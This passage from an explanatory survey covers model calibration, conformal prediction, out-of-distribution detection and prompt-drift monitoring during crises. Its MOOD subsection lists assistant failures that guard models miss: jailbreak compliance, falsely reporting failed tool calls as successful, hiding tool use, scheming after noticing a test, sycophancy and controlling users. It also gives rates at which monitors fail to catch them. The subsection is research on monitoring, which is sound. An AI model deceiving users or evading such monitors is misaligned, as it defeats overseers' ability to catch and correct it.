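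Some calibration corrections can fail even when only the question set changes. One such correction, *label smoothing*, trains a model to be slightly less than fully certain of the correct answer. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained models this way on one collection of factual questions, tested them on another, and found calibration errors as high as 1.0, the worst possible value.

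The models in the CoCA and CALIBER experiments had at most 30 billion parameters. The most capable systems may do better, but their developers rarely publish the figures needed to check.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a probability, and guarantees how often the set will contain the truth. With 99 past cases whose outcomes are known, a guarantee of 90% works like this:

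1. For each past case, compute how far off the model was, for example 1 minus the probability it gave the true label.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
3. For a new case, return every label whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

The guarantee assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that all 100 of them, old and new, could equally well have come in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Nothing here depends on the model being well calibrated. (Researchers call the share of sets that contain the truth *coverage*, which is different from the share of cases a model handles. "Hit rate" avoids the confusion.)

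A crisis breaks exchangeability because the new cases differ systematically from the old ones. The hit rate can then be above or below its target. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling the costs of AI agents, set a limit using short conversations and applied it to long ones. The hit rate was 98.8% against a target of 90%, so the system was too cautious and rejected work needlessly.

Adaptive versions correct the cutoff as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target miss rate $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$ and update it after each outcome:

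$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ controls how fast $\alpha_t$ adjusts. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises $\alpha_t$ slightly. Over a long enough run, the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ whatever happens to the data. With $\gamma=0.02$, this method brought the hit rate in *Green SARC* back to 90.0%.

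The guarantee holds only over a long run of outcomes, which is a problem in a crisis. Gibbs and Candès show that $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, so after $T$ outcomes the average miss rate is within $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$ of the target. With $\gamma = 0.02$, it takes about 1,000 outcomes to guarantee an average miss rate within five percentage points of the target.

The method can react much sooner than that, but the result may not be useful. With a 10% target, six misses in a row push $\alpha_t$ from 0.10 to below zero, and the method then returns a set containing every possible answer. This set always includes the correct answer and doesn't help a doctor, although its sudden growth is a warning.

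Newer versions are designed to recover faster. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) simulated an abrupt shift and found that standard online methods adapted poorly. A version that also corrected past predictions kept its hit rate close to the target. In one of the two simulations, the standard adaptive method's ranges were 1.3 to 2.2 times as wide as that version's. All these methods need outcomes, which may arrive too late to help.

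### When a ranking is enough

Confidence scores can be inaccurate as probabilities and still rank cases usefully. A hospital that can review 200 cases a day, in a crisis or not, only needs to know which 200 to review. In the worked example, the 200 least confident cases on a normal day contain 60 errors, compared with 20 in a random selection. In the crisis they contain about 100, compared with 80 in a random selection. The ranking still helps, but much less, and the 800 cases that aren't reviewed contain about 300 errors.

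*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) works out how well a model could rank cases by confidence. If accuracy is 60%, a perfect ranking would let the model keep 60% of the cases without error. Temperature scaling does little to close the gap between a real ranking and a perfect one, because it rescales confidence and rarely changes the order of the cases. Closing the gap requires reordering the cases, for instance with scores that combine several models or use more of the information inside one.

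A ranking can also break down. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained models to find the names of people, organizations and places in company filings, and then tested them on financial news and general tweets. For a model based on BERT, an older kind of language model, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect names fell from 0.922 on filings to 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. Its ECE did not rise. It was 0.102 on filings and about 0.07 on the other two, which means that average confidence must have fallen roughly in step with accuracy. Someone watching the average would have had a fair warning, while someone using confidence to choose which names to check would have had little to go on. (The test sets had only about 300 sentences each, so the ECE figures are rough.)

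Zheng and colleagues also tested a small generative model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using *self-consistency*, which samples five answers and treats the share that agree as the confidence. On news and tweets, the most confident group of answers was less accurate than groups with lower confidence. The five samples agreed because they shared a bias toward picking out prominent capitalized words as names.

Another signal from the same model, the probability it gave to the words of each name, held up better. Its AUROC was 0.80 on filings, 0.69 on news and 0.72 on tweets. On filings, answering only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence cut the share containing an error from 34.3% to below 2%. On news, the error share fell from 58.8% to roughly 15–25%, but only when the model answered a small share of sentences. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no signal identified a usefully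 large group of reliable sentences, even though the AUROC was higher than on news.

Ranking cases by confidence is therefore enough to decide which ones limited staff should review first, but not whether the model should be making any of the decisions. When accuracy is low across a batch, even the highest-ranked cases may be unreliable. Zheng and colleagues suggest checking for a severe shift first, sending every case to people if there is one, and relying on confidence only if there isn't. They did not build or test that first check.

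## Whether detectors recognize unfamiliar inputs

Zheng and colleagues propose checking for a severe shift before relying on a model's confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector attached to the model is the obvious candidate for detecting that shift. These detectors do well on inputs that look nothing like the training data, but they often miss a new kind of object that resembles a familiar one. In ordinary conditions, nearly all of their flags can be false alarms.

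### Two standard scores

*Maximum softmax probability* is the classifier's confidence in its top label, reused as a measure of familiarity. If the classifier gives label $c$ a raw score of $z_c$, then

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

and the detector flags any input that scores below a threshold. Take a classifier that knows only cats, airplanes and trucks. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 1 give "cat" a probability of 98.7%. So do raw scores of −4, −9 and −9, because softmax uses only the differences between them. The result shows how clearly one known label beats the others, and an input that matches none of them well can still score high. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The detector's AUROC on that noise was still 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher.

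*Mahalanobis distance* uses the classifier's internal representation of an input instead of its final probabilities. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute it in four steps:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record each one's *features* $f(x)$, the list of numbers from which the network computes its raw scores.
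2. Average the features within each class $c$ to get a center $\mu_c$.
3. Compute a matrix $\Sigma$ of how much the features vary around their class centers, and which ones vary together.
4. For a new input, find the distance to the nearest center, measured relative to that variation:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. Being 5 units from the mean adds 25 to $d(x)$ for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second, where deviations of that size are common. A large $d(x)$ means that the network represents few training examples the way it represents the input.

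Lee and colleagues tested both scores on a network trained to recognize ten kinds of animals and vehicles (the CIFAR-10 collection), using photographs of house numbers as the novel inputs. With thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images, maximum softmax probability flagged 32.5% of the house numbers, and the distance formula alone flagged 54.5%. The distance formula flagged 96.4% when the researchers also adjusted each image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class before scoring it and combined distances from several layers of the network.

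### Novel objects with familiar features

Detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify images of cats, airplanes and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Features that only separate animals from vehicles don't distinguish dogs from cats. Confidence can fail in the same way. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labeled dogs "truck" as confidently as it labeled real trucks.

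Li and colleagues then measured how much of the failure comes from the features and how much from the distance formula. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and three sets of novel images: objects from outside those classes, close-up textures, and plants and animals. For each combination they trained an *oracle*, a simple classifier that learns to separate familiar from novel images using the network's features. A real detector never gets to train on the novel images, so the oracle's performance is a rough ceiling for any detector that uses those features. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups. (The oracle can only draw a straight boundary, so a more flexible one might do somewhat better.)

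Mahalanobis distance also fell well short of the oracle, because it uses every feature, including those that don't help detect the particular novelty. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to choose which combinations of features to keep, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the choice did not transfer to other kinds of novelty. For one network, the 32 combinations that worked best for detecting new objects made the detector considerably worse at detecting textures and wildlife.

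Maximum softmax probability can also be low for familiar inputs, because some of them are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and the networks were unsure which one to name. The AUROC for separating these photographs from novel objects was only about 0.6. Striped textures, which the networks had no label for, got confidence scores indistinguishable from those of familiar images. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of familiar images, an average of 66.5% of novel images went unflagged across 14 networks and the three novel sets.

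### Larger models, ensembles and practice outliers

Detection improves with **scale**, but slowly. At that threshold, the smallest network's confidence missed 83% of the images of new objects, while that of the largest, trained on internet-scale data, missed 56%. Even with the largest network's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect, and the best real detector's was lower still. Detection improved sharply in networks whose earlier training had included the supposedly novel images. Broad training can therefore make a crisis less novel to a model if the data include something like it.

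Li and colleagues argue that ensembles become less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as training data accumulate. They tested this with a related method, which keeps a range of plausible values for the network's last layer. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single network with fixed values. This is compatible with the good calibration that Ovadia and colleagues found for ensembles on blurred images. Averaging predictions helped there because the right label was still among the options, but it can't add a missing label, such as "dog" when the only options are "cat", "airplane" and "truck".

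**Outlier exposure** adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all labels when it sees them. This improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which probably looked too different from the added images. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, as in corrupted images. A crisis may contain both new classes and familiar ones that look different, and a robotaxi that learned to be unsure about anything odd might do worse on a smoky but otherwise ordinary street.

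Giving the network an "anything else" label had similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly labeled bottles and cans "anything else" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Adding the distance and confidence scores together helped with textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets.

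### When novel data look more likely than familiar data

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that a *generative model*, which models the inputs directly, can give an unfamiliar input a high likelihood when it ought to give a low one. A model trained on the same animals and vehicles gave house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of animals and vehicles. House numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the new photographs averaged 3.464, where a *lower* figure means a higher likelihood.

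A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a familiar input consists of $d$ independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model has learned this perfectly. The log of its likelihood is then

$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2$$

For a familiar input, the sum of squares is close to $d$. For novel inputs with the same mean but a variance of $1/4$, it is close to $d/4$, so their log-likelihood is higher by about $3d/8$, or 375 when $d$ is 1,000. The novel inputs lie near the center, where likelihood is highest. Familiar inputs almost never fall there, because the center takes up a tiny part of the space.

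House numbers fit this description because their average pixel values are close to those of the animals and vehicles but vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues could raise an image's likelihood by reducing its contrast, and single-color images scored highest of all. Averaging the likelihoods of five models made almost no difference. Because darkness and fog also reduce contrast, such a model might rate images of a dark or foggy street as *more* familiar than usual, although the experiments did not include street scenes.

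A better generative model isn't reliably better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues made a statistical model of ImageNet features fit the familiar data progressively worse, it became steadily better at detecting novel objects. They also tested a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. It detected unfamiliar wildlife images reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite never having trained on them.

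### What the learnability theorems prove

These experiments leave open whether a detector that works on everything is possible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a mathematical question. The detector trains only on familiar data but must handle many possible situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with a novel one. OOD detection is *learnable* for a set of situations if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error in every one of them as its training data grow.

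Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every possible situation, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Under some further conditions, detection remains unlearnable even when the two never overlap. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that a guarantee about ever-larger training sets has little practical value. The theory is more encouraging about images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that different settings need different detectors, and that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere.

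*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the negative result to detectors of any kind. A finite training set leaves gaps, and an input that falls in a gap could be either familiar or novel. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is novel, then for any detector there is some situation in which familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, yet its expected error rate is at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. With one novel input in a thousand, that minimum is 0.0999%, just below the 0.1% error rate of a detector that never flags anything.

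They also found that detection is possible if every novel input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The detector can draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training example, accept whatever falls inside a ball and flag everything else. It never accepts a novel input, and it wrongly flags familiar inputs less often as more training examples fill in the familiar region. If the familiar region has a known maximum size, the developer can work out in advance how many examples will be enough. Detection is also possible without this minimum distance if there is a known limit on how abruptly the density of either the familiar or the novel inputs can change.

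The impossibility results concern the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data are better behaved. But the positive result holds only if someone knows $\tau$ before the crisis and measures distance in a way that puts novel inputs far from familiar ones. The cat, airplane and truck network failed the second condition because it put dogs very close to cats.

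### The same detector on a normal day and in a crisis

Suppose a detector catches 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, about what Lee and colleagues achieved on house numbers. It checks a million inputs a day. If a share $\pi$ of them is novel, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

| | 0.1% novel | 1% novel | 50% novel |
|---|---|---|---|
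| Novel inputs flagged | 950 | 9,500 | 475,000 |
| Familiar inputs flagged | 49,950 | 49,500 | 25,000 |
| Total flags | 50,900 | 59,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.9% | 16% | 95% |

On a normal day, when one input in a thousand is novel, more than 98% of the flags are false. If a crisis makes half the inputs novel, 95% of the flags are correct, but there are ten times as many. A staff sized for normal days could not review them all. Staff who have spent months dismissing flags may also keep doing so.

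The detector's AUROC is the same in all three columns because it doesn't depend on how common novel inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size. In computer security, Axelsson (1999) had already argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection software. For half its flags to be right on the normal day, the detector in the table would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to below 0.1%.

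A weaker detector that misses 66.5% of novel inputs, the average for maximum softmax probability in Li and colleagues' tests, would raise 192,500 flags in the crisis. Staff would find the alarm fairly trustworthy because 87% of those flags would be right, but the detector would also miss 332,500 novel inputs.

### Judging batches, and judging distant inputs

Defenders of OOD detectors can reply that nobody has to judge inputs one at a time. In the middle column of the table, only 1% of inputs are novel and most flags are still false, but the day's total has risen by 8,100. If inputs arrived independently, chance would normally move the total by only about 220 a day. The count would be overwhelming evidence of a change even though any single flag is probably wrong. Real inputs tend to arrive in related groups, which makes the daily total more erratic, but a rise of that size would still stand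 out in many systems. (How fast pooled tests of this kind can respond is a separate question.)

Testing inputs in batches can also make the likelihood score useful. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) tested whether a batch's likelihood was typical of the training data, rather than treating high likelihood as a sign of familiarity. Their test flags a batch if its average negative log-likelihood is too far above or below the training average. They set the threshold by measuring how much the average varied across many batches of familiar data. The table shows how often the test flagged batches made up entirely of novel images.

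| Training images | Novel images | Batch of 2 | Batch of 10 | Batch of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Animals and vehicles | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Clothing | Printed letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For house numbers, the false alarm rate was about 1%. The test did much worse on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs similar to the animal and vehicle photographs but with 100 classes. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

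The letters were undetectable because their likelihoods happened to match those of the clothing almost perfectly, so larger batches couldn't help. A different kind of generative model, trained on the same clothing, flagged 99% of the letter batches with only two images in each. An operator would have no obvious way to know beforehand which model would miss the next kind of unfamiliar input.

Pooling could extract some signal even from the score that failed on dogs. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.537 means the two averages differ by about 0.13 standard deviations. That difference is too small to be useful for one image but would show up clearly in the average of a few thousand. However, a batch of dogs would look much like a batch of cats, so an ordinary increase in cat images could trigger the same alarm.

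The defenders also reply that detectors work well on inputs that are different enough. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used set of tests, defines *near* novelty as new classes in a familiar style and *far* novelty as new classes with an obvious change of style or setting. In the updated tests of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), every detector did worse on the near cases, often by a large margin. Hendrycks and Gimpel had seen the same pattern in text. They trained a model to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, and its confidence separated tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80, but only 0.61 for blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers.

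A crisis usually affects many inputs at once, which makes it easier to detect, but how much it changes each input varies more. Wildfire smoke could change every pixel that a robotaxi's camera records, and a market collapse can produce price swings larger than any in the training data. But a dark traffic signal changes only a small part of a street scene, and a new disease can look much like a familiar one. In such cases, a hospital or a robotaxi company might learn from the daily count that something had changed without being able to tell which patients or intersections needed a human. Knowing that much would be enough to justify Zheng and colleagues' proposal to send every case to people, if enough people were available.

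## Perplexity and embedding distance in language models

Researchers can list what an image classifier trained on, so they can tell which photographs are new to it. This is harder with a large language model, which has trained on an enormous amount of text, often from a private collection. Detectors for text mostly rely on perplexity or embedding distance, both of which respond to unusual text, so they may miss a crisis that someone describes in ordinary words.

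### How the two scores work

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. *Perplexity* measures how badly it predicted the tokens that actually came. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the four words of "The power is out" probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is $0.0001^{-1/4}=10$, the same as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely words at every step. If the last word were "purple", with a probability of 0.00002, the perplexity would be 100. But in a 400-token message with a perplexity of 10, the same swap would raise it only to about 10.2, because the formula averages over the whole text.

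An embedding-distance score takes four steps:

1. Run the text through a language model, which turns each token into an embedding that depends on the surrounding words.
2. Combine the token embeddings into one embedding for the whole text, usually by averaging them.
3. Do the same for a collection of familiar reference texts.
4. Measure how far the new text lies from the reference texts.

The last step can use Mahalanobis distance, as with images, or the distance to the nearest reference texts. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on decision systems built from language models, uses the second.

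Averaging token embeddings can also hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in which every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only averages can't separate the two groups. Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to give more weight. They tested it on a model trained to summarize BBC articles, with CNN and Daily Mail articles as the unfamiliar text. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar articles, the best older method missed 74% of the unfamiliar ones and AP-OOD missed 13%.

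### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

Hofmann and colleagues list several obstacles to using such detectors on large language models. The training data are often secret and so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them. Training also happens in several phases, each with different data, so it isn't clear which phase's data should count as familiar. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) add in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that even with full access to the data, averaging over the whole training set would take too much computation, and a small sample could easily be biased.

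Perplexity partly avoids this problem because computing it requires only the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and found that statements with low perplexity tended to consist of word sequences common in those data.

But common word sequences can describe an uncommon event. During a blackout, someone might ask a chatbot, "My insulin has been out of the fridge since yesterday. Is it still safe?" Every word is ordinary, and the model has probably trained on many similar questions. A list of Welsh villages that someone wants alphabetized would probably have higher perplexity, although nothing is wrong.

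One way to discount rare words is to compare two models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) describes a detector that uses the ratio between the likelihoods a text gets from a pretrained model and from a version fine-tuned for a particular job. Both models give a Welsh place name about equally low likelihood, so its rarity mostly cancels out, and the ratio mainly reflects how closely the text resembles the fine-tuning data. For a bank's customer service model, this is a much clearer standard of familiarity than resemblance to everything on the internet. Like other detectors that read only the inputs, it would still miss a pure concept shift.

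The perplexity of a model's own answer is a different and weak signal. Liu and colleagues found that, on a set of commonsense questions, it separated a small model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. Their best alternative, based on how close the model came to choosing other words, reached 0.69.

Perplexity can be low even when a model fails. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on BBC articles often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that is easy to predict. In their own test, the perplexity of the model's summaries had an AUROC of 0.42 for detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles, which is worse than guessing.

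### Covid articles and company reports

Hofmann and colleagues tested detectors on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a public text collection from 2020. Of the unfamiliar texts they used, the closest to a crisis was a 2022 set of articles about long Covid. The others were tweets, clinical records, posts from the forum 4chan, and annual reports that public companies filed between 1993 and 2020. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar texts that a detector failed to flag when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones.

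| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity: AUROC | Perplexity: missed | AP-OOD: AUROC | AP-OOD: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.992 | 3% | 0.991 | 2% |
| Long Covid articles | 0.895 | 69% | 0.918 | 40% |
| Clinical records | 0.859 | 65% | 0.864 | 57% |
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 73% | 0.880 | 88% |
| Company reports | 0.483 | 87% | 0.681 | 91% |

Perplexity missed more than two-thirds of the Covid articles at this threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.895. Clinical records scored almost as high, so the detector may have responded largely to medical language. A fairer test would compare the Covid articles with articles about familiar diseases. The Covid articles were also written after the pandemic began, about an illness that already had a name, so they are likely to look quite different from a patient's first description of strange symptoms.

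Perplexity was no better than guessing on the company reports. The reports cover the years of the 2008 financial crisis, but the test did not measure those years separately. Company reports are formulaic, so the wording of a report on a disaster may be as easy to predict as that of a report on a good year.

### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues built their benchmark, MOOD, to test whether OOD detectors can catch failures that a guard model was not trained to recognize. Commercial guard models have trained on so many kinds of unsafe conversation that it is hard to find a kind missing from their training data. The researchers therefore trained their own guard model on about 85,000 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, which left out seven kinds of failure, and about 534,000 general instruction-following examples.

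They tried four kinds of detector:

- an *ensemble* of five guard models, which takes the highest of their five scores
- the *perplexity* of the conversation, according to a model fine-tuned on the safe conversations
- the *Mahalanobis distance* of the conversation's last-token embedding from those of the safe conversations
- an *instruction-tuned model* that states how certain it is that the conversation is acceptable

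For the last three, they added the detector's score to the guard model's. They gave the detector as much weight as they could without making the combination worse at catching familiar unsafe conversations. Every threshold wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

The guard model caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on. The table shows the share it caught in the seven new sets, alone and with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance added. These results are for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B.

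| Test set | What the assistant does | Guard alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request worded to get around its safety training | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | Invents a function, or reports that a failed call worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Conceals function calls from the user | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 0.6% |
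| Scheming | Notes that it may be in a test and plans for later harm | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of being truthful | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | Tries to control what the user does | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| **Average** | | **38.8%** | **45.7%** |

With a single detector added, the average was 44.8% for Mahalanobis distance, 43.1% for perplexity and 41.2% for stated certainty. The ensemble averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than one guard model, because its five members nearly always agreed.

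The detectors helped least on the failures that the guard model almost never caught. Feng and colleagues introduce their proposal with an assistant that lies about a failed function call, but every method caught less than 3% of the conversations in that test set. Perplexity failed there because only a few tokens were odd, just as "purple" hardly changes the score of a long message. It did better on sycophancy, where unexpected flattery fills the whole reply.

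However, adding detectors improved results with little extra compute. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters caught 29.3% alone and 36.7% with both detectors, while one with 32 billion parameters caught 36.0% alone. But when Feng and colleagues halved the allowed false positive rate to 0.5%, the gain from adding perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or both shrank to at most about two percentage points.

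They also tested whether more varied training would make the detectors unnecessary, by training each guard model on six of the seven failures and testing it on the seventh. This helped a lot with scheming, but on most of the other sets it did about as well as combining the alarms of guard models that had each trained on one extra failure. Training on many past emergencies might prepare a model for the next one just as unevenly.

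MOOD's test sets consist of alignment failures, in which the assistant misbehaves. They do not include crises, in which the assistant may behave as usual while its users' circumstances change.

The benchmark's 500 harmless conversations, which were machine-translated into Swahili, are more relevant to a crisis. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added.

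Feng and colleagues then tried their proposed remedy, adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define "familiar" for the Mahalanobis detector. False positives fell to 7.6%, and the detector still caught as many failures as before. This is encouraging for crises because the detector can be updated by recomputing an average and a matrix, without retraining the guard model. Someone would still have to find 20 representative conversations and confirm that they were harmless. A crisis could also produce many kinds of unusual message, rather than a single, uniform shift like a change of language.

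### Surprising statements and the internal signal of truth

Perplexity would be useful in a crisis if models became less reliable as text became more surprising. Haller and colleagues found that this pattern often appears in a language model's internal state. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using that state, and also asked the model directly whether each statement was true. They then altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation or the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and trained and tested new probes on the altered versions.

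On simple factual statements, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's internal state separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The separation weakened as altered versions of the statements rose in perplexity, as it did on three harder sets of questions. This weakening occurred even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Across ten models, the decline with one type of probe was steepest in the largest, at 70 billion parameters, and very slight in a small Gemma model.

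A rise in perplexity can therefore be a reason to trust a model less, but low perplexity is weak evidence that the model is reliable. Translating the statements into French and Spanish weakened the signal considerably without measurably raising perplexity. Some subjects with low perplexity, such as US history, were among the more fragile, while electrical engineering had higher perplexity but was less fragile.

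Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are artificial. They changed the wording of statements, but a crisis can make a statement false without changing its wording. "The airport is open" has the same perplexity on the day the airport closes, and a probe cannot detect the closure.

### Monitoring a whole day's prompts

A chatbot company can also look for changes in the mix of messages it receives. Pooling many messages reveals small changes, as it does with images. If a blackout affected 5% of a million daily prompts and moved their embeddings by one standard deviation in the same direction, the day's average would move by 0.05 standard deviations, about 50 times the typical chance variation if the prompts were independent.

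The harder problem in practice is that prompts also vary on ordinary days, because weekends, exams and football finals all change what people ask. The baseline also becomes outdated. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tracked the average embedding of web documents by year and found that, within one collection, it moved about as far as the distance between two separate collections in 2013. A company that compared today's prompts with those from several years ago would find a large difference even without a crisis.

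Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, address another difficulty, which is that nobody knows in advance what to look for. A monitor that counts mentions of power cuts would detect a blackout quickly and miss an epidemic. One that looks for any change at all is less sensitive to each. Their monitor changes what it looks for as messages arrive, and works like a series of bets:

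1. Using only earlier messages, choose a score $f_t$ that should be high if a suspected change has happened, such as 1 for a message that mentions a power cut and 0 for any other.
2. When the next message arrives, subtract the average of $f_t$ over a *calibration set* of normal messages. Call the result $r_t$.
3. Update the running total, $M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t)$, where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet.
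4. Raise an alarm when $M_t$ reaches a limit.

If 2% of normal messages mention a power cut and $\lambda_t$ is 0.5, a message that mentions one multiplies the total by 1.49, and any other message multiplies it by 0.99. With a large enough calibration set and a limit of 10,000, the monitor will process at least 10,000 normal messages on average before a false alarm. In practice, 30 calibration messages were enough to control false alarms.

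Zhou and colleagues tested this on three real data sets, including one from an AI scribe that writes up medical visits. Adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false alarm rate. When the change was narrow and easy to describe, the fastest monitors used a language model to suggest, in words, what might have changed. An alarm labelled "power cut" is much more useful to staff than one that shows only that an average has moved. But the guarantee on false alarms holds only while nothing changes, so a harmless event such as a football final could still set off an alarm.

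*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft monitors prompts in office software with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules keep developers from reading the prompts, so a language model classifies each interaction along 21 dimensions, such as subject, purpose and tone, and the system adds up the results every day. The developers use the totals to keep their test questions representative of real use. The totals could in principle also reveal a sudden emergency, but only if it changed the results on at least one of the 21 dimensions.

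### Giving the model the news

A system can look up what is happening instead of waiting for an alarm. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Yang and colleagues describe this as a remedy for distribution shift that needs little or no retraining. They cite work with a database of 1.4 trillion tokens in which larger and more varied collections covered more subjects. They also warn that irrelevant documents can make answers worse. The successes they cite are mostly in specialized subjects, where good documents already exist. In the first hour of a disaster, there may be few reports to find, and some may be wrong.

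Retrieval can also make a perplexity alarm less sensitive. Once an article about a blackout is in the prompt, words such as "outage" and "generator" become easier to predict, so later messages about the blackout have lower perplexity. An operator who wanted to use both retrieval and the alarm would need to score each message before adding the article.

The search also has to find news about the crisis. During a blackout, someone might ask what time the nearest pharmacy closes without mentioning the blackout. A search for pharmacies may return the usual opening hours, and the model could then give a fluent, well-sourced answer that sends the person to a closed pharmacy.

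## Crises that leave the inputs looking normal

A question about a pharmacy's closing time reads the same during a blackout as on any other day, but the right answer is different. An alarm that monitors only the inputs cannot detect this kind of change, called a pure concept shift. Most real crises leave some other trace, but it may be faint or in data that nobody collects.

### Why an alarm that reads only inputs must fail

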